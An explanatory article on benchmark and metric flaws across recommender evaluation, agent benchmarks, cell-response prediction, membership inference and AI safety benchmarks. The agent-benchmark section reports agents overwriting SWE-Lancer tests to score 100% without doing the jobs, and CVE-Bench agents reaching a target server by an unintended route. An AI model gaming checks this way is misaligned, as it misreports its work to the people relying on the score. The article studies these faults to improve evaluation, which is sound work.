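With 10,000 items and 100 samples, sampled ranks of 1, 2 and 3 become estimated ranks of 1, 101 and 201. Only items with no sampled competitor above them now count towards Recall@10. This is a great improvement, but an item truly ranked 100th still has a 37% chance of being counted. Krichene and Rendle also derived a correction that accepts some bias to reduce variance. Both corrections identified the better recommender more often than the uncorrected metrics, although the corrected scores were noisier. They advised avoiding sampling wherever possible.

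A sample of 100 items still cannot resolve ranks finer than about 1% of the catalogue, whatever formula is applied afterwards. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls this a blind spot and addresses it by doubling a user's sample as long as the hidden item ranks first, which uses more computation where ranks are hardest to tell apart. On data from Pinterest, this reduced the average error in a score that favours high ranks from between 2.6% and 4.3% to less than 2%, with about 300 sampled items per user instead of 500. It also correctly picked the best of five recommenders by the same score, computed on the top ten, in 84 of 100 repetitions, compared with at most 60 for fixed samples.

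### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching a database or booking a flight. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on requests from a simulated customer, and an agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state for those is an unchanged database.

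An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks were impossible in this sense. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks were impossible. A few other tasks required the reply to contain certain text from the database, and an agent that printed the whole database would pass those too.

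The GPT-4o agent may still have had some skill. Its 35% score could, for example, come from completing 40% of the possible tasks and correctly refusing 27% of the impossible ones, whereas the do-nothing agent completes 0% and "refuses" 100%. The formula for subtracting chance would give the GPT-4o agent a score below zero, which is no more informative than the raw score. Reporting results for possible and impossible tasks separately would distinguish the two agents.

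Agents also lose marks by making mistaken changes to the environment, which an agent that does nothing cannot do. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that, on τ-bench's airline tasks, each additional mistaken action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92%.

τ-bench's measure of reliability makes this worse. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent trials. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would have a pass^2 of 36% and a pass^4 of 13%. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so it stays at 38% for any k. Real agents are more consistent on some tasks than on others, so their scores fall more slowly than this, but a measure intended to reward dependability gives full marks to inaction.

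Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* has since reduced the 50 airline tasks to 26, leaving out those with faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests or dates already in the past. In March 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released τ³-bench with corrected task sets and marked the original version as outdated. Correcting the answer keys alone does not remove the credit for doing nothing, because the correct outcome of an impossible request is still an unchanged database. Anyone using the newer versions can measure the score for doing nothing by running an agent that takes no action.

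Zhu and colleagues found similar faults in WebArena and SWE-Lancer. WebArena tests agents on websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades the replies accepted an empty reply. This and other grading faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing any job. In 2024, researchers also reported that a program that gave the same reply to every question had reached top win rates on automatic chatbot benchmarks.

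Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, not a random sample. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and seven had grading that did not reliably indicate success. The team's checklist asks developers to compare results with suitable baselines and to investigate whenever agents pass a task suspiciously often. The second check exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability that some of the team had helped to build. Agents kept succeeding at one type of attack because they could reach the target server without going through the website they were supposed to exploit. When the developers closed this route, success rates fell by 10 percentage points.

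## Cell-response prediction: scores that a constant average can match

An agent that did nothing scored well on τ-bench because inaction was the right answer to many of its tasks. Similarly, a system that always gives the same answer can score well if the right answers are all similar. This happened in biology, in tests of models that predict how cells respond to a perturbation, such as an altered gene or an added drug.

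In Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in each of many cells, then count the RNA molecules that each cell makes from every gene. Averaging over cells with the same change, or perturbation, gives an expression profile, a list of thousands of numbers showing how active each gene is. Researchers can't test every gene and gene combination in every cell type, so they train models to predict the profiles of untested perturbations. Scores for these models are meant to measure how well they predict what is particular to each perturbation.

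### Why almost any prediction scores well

Suppose a cell has six genes. Most perturbations stress the cell, which raises gene B and lowers gene C. The perturbation in this example also raises gene E.

| Gene | No change (control cells) | Average response | Noisy model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
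| E | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The no-change prediction copies the control cells, which received no perturbation. The average response is the mean profile of all perturbed cells in the training data, so it is the same for every perturbation. The noisy model is the only one that predicts the rise in gene E, but it is off by half a unit on every other gene.

| Score | No change | Average response | Noisy model |
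|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of expression | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| R² of expression | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of changes from control | undefined | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of changes from the average response | 0 | undefined | 0.60 |

All three predictions score at least 0.9 on the first two measures, because gene A is much more active than gene F whatever anyone does to the cell. Real profiles contain thousands of genes that barely change. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) describes the plain correlation as "typically very close to 1" in a table of each measure's strengths and weaknesses.

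Researchers therefore often subtract the control profile first and correlate the predicted changes with the observed ones, a score known as Pearson delta. This removes the differences between genes but keeps whatever all perturbations have in common. Write a perturbation's effect as m + s, where m is the shared part and s is the specific part. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between m alone and the full effect is

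|m| / √(|m|² + |s|²)

Pearson delta is close to this cosine when the changes average about zero across genes. If the shared part is twice as large as the specific part, a constant prediction of m scores 0.89.

The noisy model does worse than the average response on the first three scores, although only the noisy model has any information about this perturbation. Only the last score, which subtracts the average response instead of the control, reflects that information.

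### Simple predictions against deep models

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compares GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes, with the no-change prediction, a linear gene-network model and an earlier neural network called CPA on single-gene perturbations. This comparison left out the average response, which turned out to be much harder to beat.

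*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested GEARS, CPA and five foundation models, which learn from large collections of cells before being adapted to a task. One dataset, by Norman and colleagues, covers perturbations of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs. The models trained on all the single-gene perturbations and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The researchers measured error on the 1,000 most active genes and repeated the test with five random splits.

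Every model had a substantially larger error than an additive prediction, which adds the two genes' separately measured effects. The additive prediction uses information about each gene, so a model with a larger error may still have learned something. But the additive prediction cannot predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum, and predicting interactions is the main reason to want a more complex model. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and no model detected them better than the no-change prediction.

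Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three more datasets to test predictions for single genes whose perturbations were absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat the average response or a simple linear model. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, one of the foundation models, hardly varied between perturbations. A linear model trained on perturbations in another cell line was the only method that consistently did best. The researchers had asked the models' developers to check their code. For pairs of genes, they obtained the same overall result with Pearson delta and with other sets of genes. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer independently reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models.

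Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, looked for the cause in ten datasets. The average response had a higher Pearson delta than CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten. They then measured the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect. The mean similarity was 0.76 in a dataset by Adamson and colleagues, 0.50 in Norman's and 0.32 in a large screen of the cancer cell line K562.

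Some of this similarity comes from the choice of genes, because Adamson's team perturbed genes involved in one cellular process, which were likely to have similar effects. A general reaction to damage also contributes. In the cell line RPE1, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because many perturbations damaged chromosomes and the cells stopped dividing.

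Across the ten datasets, the strength of this shared effect correlated at 0.91 with scGPT's Pearson delta and at 0.95 with GEARS's. A model's published score therefore depended heavily on which dataset its developers chose. When Viñas Torné and colleagues subtracted the average perturbed profile instead of the control, this correlation fell to an average of 0.21 across methods. All the methods then scored poorly on unseen single genes, though scGPT scored slightly higher than the others.

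They also measured centroid accuracy, which is how often a predicted profile is closer to the right perturbation's profile than to another's. Most methods barely beat the average response. But scGPT, which Pearson delta had ranked below a constant prediction, did well on genes involved in basic processes such as protein production. Its predictions also partly distinguished the unseen perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that don't (an AUROC of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5).

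### A floor and a ceiling

Mejia, Miller and colleagues, most of them at the company Shift Bioscience, argued in *Diversity by Design* (2025) that the metrics were at fault. They built a positive control by randomly splitting the cells that received one perturbation into two halves and using one half to "predict" the other. This technical duplicate shows how well a repeat of the experiment would do, so it gives a realistic ceiling, and the average response gives the floor. A score can then be rescaled so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, as in the chance correction for anomaly detectors. That correction used a perfect system as its ceiling, but with data this noisy even a perfect model could not match the measurements exactly.

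On the K562 screen, the duplicate, which was supposed to mark the best achievable score, had the worst mean squared error over all genes of the predictions compared, behind both the average response and the control. Sampling noise caused this, since each half had only 32 cells while the average response came from thousands.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a perturbation shifts 25 of 8,192 genes by 0.5 each, and each gene's expression has a variance of 0.1 from cell to cell. The average response misses all 25 shifts, for a total squared error of 25 × 0.25 = 6.25. The duplicate, averaged over 32 cells, captures the shifts but adds noise to every gene, for a total of 8,192 × 0.1/32 = 25.6. On the 25 genes that changed, its error is only 0.08. (The noise in the half being predicted adds the same amount to both totals.) A metric that ranks a repeat of the experiment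 below a constant could also rank a very good model below it.

Mejia and colleagues therefore weighted each gene's error by how strongly its response distinguished that perturbation from the others. The duplicate then scored best and the average response scored about zero on a weighted R². They also used the weighted error to train GEARS, since training on ordinary squared error encourages a model to predict the average. GEARS's median weighted R² on Norman's pairs then rose from −0.068 to 0.555, close to the duplicate's. The faulty metric had thus hurt GEARS during training as well as in the rankings.

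GEARS improved on the metric it was trained to optimise, as might be expected, but its unweighted correlation on the most affected genes also rose. Its result was much weaker for genes that were never perturbed in the training data, where it beat the average response only on the 5% of perturbations with the most affected genes. The comparison on pairs also used the average and the control as baselines, and both are easier to beat than the additive prediction.

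A later preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. It found that squared error and Pearson delta often failed to separate positive from negative controls, while weighted and rank-based metrics separated them consistently. On those weighted and rank-based metrics, deep models beat the average, control and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

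Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze accept that shared effects inflate Pearson delta, but they also see problems with the replacements. Subtracting the average response makes a score harder to interpret and leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed leaves out every negative example. In the six-gene table, a score based only on gene E would give the noisy model a perfect result, even though the model predicts false changes in genes A, D and F. Weighting all the genes reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an error on a low-weight gene has little effect on the score.

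The strongest evidence that an ordinary error score can hide a model's skill comes from simulated cells, whose true responses are known. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such cells. Its error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the average response's 0.606, so anyone using the error alone would have rejected it. But its centroid accuracy was 0.962, which means it could tell nearly all the perturbations apart.

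### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a combination of metrics in a public competition in 2025. More than 1,200 teams predicted the effects of perturbations on human stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the organisers scored the predictions on average error over all genes, on identifying the affected genes, and on discrimination, which ranks the true profiles by their distance from the prediction.

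Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise a score below the baseline's, so teams could let the error grow and concentrate on the other two metrics. This mattered because they could raise the discrimination score by simply multiplying their predictions. The distance between a prediction p and a true profile t, both measured as changes from control, was Σ|p − t| over all genes. When p is tiny, the distance is roughly Σ|t|, so the nearest profile is always the one with the weakest effect. When p is larger than t on every gene, the distance becomes

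Σ|p| − Σ sign(p)·t

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how well the directions of change agree. Scaling up a cautious prediction can therefore reveal real information, but it makes the predicted sizes wrong. The third-place team chose its scaling factor to suit this metric.

*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some participants also found they could multiply their scores by transforming the data, for example by increasing its variance, and that random data treated this way sometimes beat the top models. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) recounts that the team's regression model, first described in 1970, led the table for a while and finished 15th. The winning team added simple statistics to its neural network and reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat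 statistical baselines on two of the three metrics.

The organisers added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. For the next round, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), they combined six metrics and made the task harder by having teams predict responses in cell lines for which they received only unperturbed profiles. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won in November. All of the top seven teams drew on real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The rules allowed any training data, so the ranking partly reflects who had the most useful experiments. That fits Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' finding that data from other perturbations helped more than a large collection of ordinary cells.

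### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent benchmarks report several properties of the predictions separately. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six predictors and three reference baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine had a Pearson delta above 0.9, but their overlap with the 50 most affected genes was only about 0.35. On unseen drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but the predicted changes were less than a third of the true size.

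Error could even fall while gene recovery got worse. When Mao and colleagues chose test genes that were less similar to the training genes, the squared error fell by about 10%, but the overlap with the most affected genes also fell, by 23%. The ranking of models also depended on the metric. On a set of cancer cell lines, the model PRNet was best at finding affected genes, while BioLORD was best at predicting expression levels.

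Scoring one cell at a time can also hide a model's skill. In *Score Distributions, Not Cells*, Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) trained three classifiers to identify which of 380 treatments a cell had received. The classifiers scored between 0.18 and 0.31 on single cells (macro-F1, the average F1 across treatments). When the researchers averaged each classifier's probabilities over all the cells with one treatment, it identified the right treatment 97.6% to 100% of the time.

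The classifiers looked poor because the cell populations overlap. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a treatment raises its mean by 0.2. The best rule for deciding whether a single cell was treated is right 54% of the time, but applied to the average of 1,000 cells, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. These classifiers recognised treatments they had trained on, so the result is about measurement and does not show that anyone can predict a new treatment's effect. On the Challenge's stem cell data, the pooled classifier score identified real perturbations more reliably than the Challenge's discrimination score did.

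Researchers still disagree about how much the deep models have learned. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a simple linear model beat every deep variant it tested on a standard dataset. Three of those variants had a Pearson delta between 0.08 and 0.21. An "oracle" that used the true answer to pick the most similar training perturbations and averaged their responses reached 0.59, so there was plenty left to predict. Better metrics can show that a model captures something the average response does not, but the model may still capture too little to replace an experiment.

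*Where Simple Baselines Fail* calls the debate ill-posed because benchmarks mix easy perturbations with hard ones. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, with scores measured between a floor and a ceiling, so a better model could hardly show an advantage on them. Researchers also haven't agreed on which predictions matter. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, points out that the new metrics effectively measure only the average shift in expression, so they miss cases where some cells respond strongly and others not at all. Viñas Torné and colleagues, and Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, suggest looking beyond expression profiles to outcomes that biologists care about, such as whether cells multiply or how they interact.

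## Scores driven by a confounding variable

A constant prediction could match deep models of cell responses because the score mostly reflected what all perturbations have in common. Other metrics give random and constant systems bad scores and reliably track a real difference, but not the one researchers wanted to measure. That difference was often the age of a text in tests of membership inference, and it is often a model's general capability in AI safety benchmarks.

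### Guessing membership from the date

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text or image was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted works, to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, and to test methods for making a model "unlearn" something. The simplest attack measures the model's loss (prediction error) on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low.

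A sound test of a membership inference attack starts by randomly splitting a collection in half. Researchers train a model on one half, the members, and test whether the attack can distinguish them from the other half, the non-members. The two halves differ only in whether the model trained on them. But developers of large models rarely provide a random sample that they kept out of training, so researchers have assembled test sets afterwards. They took members from sources the model had probably trained on and non-members from elsewhere, often from texts published after the training data ended.

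The articles' dates are a confounding variable. An article from 2023 mentions people and events that are absent from the training data of a model trained in 2020, so the model's loss on it tends to be high. An older article may have a low loss because the training data covers its subject, even if the data doesn't include that article.

If a membership inference attack's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training on a text shifts its score by 0.1, the attack has an AUROC of 0.53 on a random split, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If a difference in age between training and held-out texts shifts the scores by a further 1.2, the AUROC rises to 0.82. It would still be 0.80 if training had no effect on the scores.

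*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) presents blind baselines for eight published test sets. These baselines use only the text or an image's caption, not the model. Some results in the table are AUROCs, and the others are the share of members that a method identified while wrongly flagging 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
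|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | Found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Pages from before March 2020 | Pages from after August 2023 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
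| arXiv, all against one month | All papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | Found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Books from Project Gutenberg | More of its books, collected separately | Found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

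The baselines are very simple. For WikiMIA, a program that extracted the dates in each text and checked whether the latest was before 2023 found 52.3% of the members, more than the best attack. A classifier that used only which words occur in the text found 94.7%. For the fifth test set, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms.

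Narrowing the gap in time helped but did not remove the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a template for a conference with a deadline that month. The LAION-MI dataset excludes captions that a classifier could easily tell apart, to try to match members and non-members. The two groups then looked alike on average, but some characters, including Russian letters, were still much more common in the members' captions.

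Three of the eight wins are by less than one percentage point, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild some test sets that were not public. For BookMIA, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's, when they kept each author's books entirely in either the training set or the test set. But a blind baseline can show that a test is unsound without beating the attack, because on a sound test it would have an AUROC of 0.5, or find 1% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. Every baseline in the table did better than that.

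Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations "tell us nothing about membership leakage". The attacks themselves may still extract some information about membership from the model, but the published scores can't show whether they do. An attack could extract some and still lose to the blind classifiers, because they learned from labelled members and non-members, an advantage that a simple loss threshold does not have.

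### Blind baselines in newer tests

Test sets released after this work often had the same fault. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, ran blind baselines on newer sets, including some image sets. On WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.999 and the best published attack 0.998. On a set whose non-members were generated by DALL-E, a baseline that used simple pixel statistics could tell generated images from photographs almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 against 0.840 for the best attack. WikiMIA-hard was much better, with 0.577 for the baseline and 0.640 for the best attack.

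LAION-MI also seemed sound in this study, because the baseline identified only 1.1% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. That baseline used the images, whereas Das and colleagues had identified 8.9% using the captions. A blind baseline at chance level therefore shows only that it detected no difference in the features it used. Emelyanov and colleagues used random splits for their own experiments, so they did not have to search for every possible difference.

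Some researchers now include a blind baseline in the method itself. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that makes predictions from tables of data had trained on a given table. They queried the model with altered versions of each table, and a classifier used the responses to guess whether the table was in the training data. They then repeated the whole procedure with a "blind" model that had trained on none of these tables. The classifier's score with the blind model must come from differences between the tables, so they reported the excess over this score as the evidence of membership.

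| Model under test | AUROC | AUROC with the blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| TabDPT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |

Most of the classifier's improvement over guessing on TabDPT did not depend on membership, though without the blind model, its score of 0.70 would look like clear evidence that TabDPT reveals its training data. The evidence that SAP-RPT-1-OSS does so is strong. However, subtracting the blind model's score is only an approximate correction, because the blind model also differs in design from the model being tested. If it reacts less to differences between tables, the remaining excess will be too large.

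Wahdany and colleagues attacked whole datasets because, by their summary of earlier work, attacks on single items barely beat guessing on large models trained on a lot of data. Those attacks had looked stronger than they were because the test sets were confounded.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

AI safety benchmarks test properties such as whether a model is truthful, unbiased or hard to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how closely scores on these benchmarks follow general capability. They use the word safetywashing for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. If a larger model scores higher on a safety benchmark only because it is better at answering questions, its developer can advertise a safety gain without having done any safety work.

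Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models. A model's capabilities score is its value on this sum:

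capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled result and each w its weight. This single number captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. They arranged all safety scores so that higher meant safer.

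| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.78 |
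| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Not relying on stereotypes when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests with an adversarial ending | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
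| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The correlations with training compute were similar. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

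They also found that arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure predicted the results poorly. Two ways of scoring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, gave opposite results. One was the Brier score, which for simple right-or-wrong predictions is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

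where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Only the first part concerns calibration. A model that is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is 0.0925, and lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A score based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

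The figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them in experiments on supervising strong models, but few people would read a high GPQA score as a sign that a model is safe. Twenty-six models are also too few to show reliably whether a correlation near 0.4 falls above or below that threshold. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.06 to 0.64. The correlations around 0.8 are much more reliable.

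### Different causes of the same correlation

Ren and colleagues say that a high correlation with capability indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". The correlation alone does not show this, because greater capability may make a model safer. For example, a model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case a valid test of truthfulness should correlate with capability.

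Take the first section's score model, with S as the score, T as the safety property and capability, K, as the confounder. Suppose that capability also affects T:

T = cK + u

S = aT + bK + e

where u is the part of the safety property that capability does not determine. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

S = (ac + b)K + au + e

The correlation between the score S and capability K depends only on the sum ac + b. If all three quantities have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 can arise with a = 0 and b = 0.8, in which case the score does not depend on safety. It can also arise with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.8, in which case the benchmark measures safety perfectly and capability improves safety. Testing more models would not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same pattern of S and K. The correlation could even come from a third factor, such as a developer that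 can afford both more computation and more safety training. Truong and Koyejo point out more generally in *AI Measurement Science* that quite different causal structures can imply the same responses, so nobody can establish validity from the responses alone.

WMDP illustrates the second case. Its score has one of the strongest correlations with capability in the table, at −0.88, but Ren and colleagues do not treat this as a flaw. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, and more capable models have more of it, so a valid test should show this correlation.

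Experiments that change T and K separately would provide better evidence. Researchers could fine-tune a model to give stereotyped answers, confirm that its capabilities score stays the same, and see whether its bias score gets worse. They could also rewrite a benchmark's questions in simpler language. If the score depends on bias and not on reading, it should stay the same. Ren and colleagues report one comparison of this kind using AdvGLUE, which adds typos, swapped words and other changes meant to fool a model to ordinary language tasks. AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary tasks, so the adversarial changes did little to separate the benchmark from capability.

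An independent measure of the safety property, such as audits of a model's real conversations, would also help. Suppose that a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and the audit has a correlation of 0.6 with capability. If the benchmark and the audit have a correlation of 0.48 with each other, capability explains all of it, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If their correlation is 0.8, then the partial correlation, which removes the effect of capability, is

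(0.8 − 0.48) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.67

and the benchmark says a good deal about safety among equally capable models. Ren and colleagues had no such independent measure.

The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. Ren and colleagues used chat models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of the time. If a score had a correlation of 0.81 with capability across this whole group, the correlation would be only 0.33 among models with a quarter of the spread in capability and the same variation from other sources. TruthfulQA could therefore still be useful for comparing two training methods on one model, provided that the other variation reflects truthfulness. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can hold the model constant, but they expect people to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular, because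 using a larger model is an easy way to raise the score.

The practical advice is sounder than the inference about validity, because it holds even if the benchmark is valid. If a safety property improves with capability anyway, safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist in larger models. Developers also shouldn't credit safety work for a higher score without showing that the score exceeds what capability alone would predict.

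### Item response theory

Ren and colleagues used each benchmark's total score. Several studies in 2026 looked at individual questions instead, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m gives the desired answer to question j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ equals b, the probability is 50%. Take a question with b = 0 and two models with abilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1, the models pass with probabilities of 73% and 27%. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the second question says much more about which model is stronger. Researchers estimate all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which model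 passed which question.

"Ability" here means whatever the questions reward, such as refusing harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, applied this model to 192 language models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The study estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. It then used factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete scores to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

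One factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not clearly decide between two factors and three. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but describe these names as summaries, not validated properties. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

Refusal strictness is a confounder. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model that refused everything would get nearly full marks on the five harmful-request benchmarks, much as an agent that did nothing passed the impossible tasks in τ-bench. Its unweighted average over all eight benchmarks would be at least about 60%.

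These results show that the eight benchmarks do not all measure one thing, whether capability or safety. But the study included no capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether any of the three factors mainly measures capability. The truthfulness factor might, because TruthfulQA helps to define it, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

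Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, is a more direct test because it includes both kinds of benchmark. It covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It allows each model to have more than one ability. With two, the usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d sets the question's difficulty. If a₁ is near zero and a₂ is large, the question measures the second ability, whatever its benchmark is called.

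The researchers did not give the program labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which were easy to recognise as safety and general reasoning from the questions that depended on each. The same two emerged when the researchers repeated the analysis. Benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful content mostly followed the safety dimension, while BBQ followed the reasoning dimension and WMDP was negatively correlated with it. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts were closer to safety and its harmless ones closer to reasoning, so its average score mixes the two.

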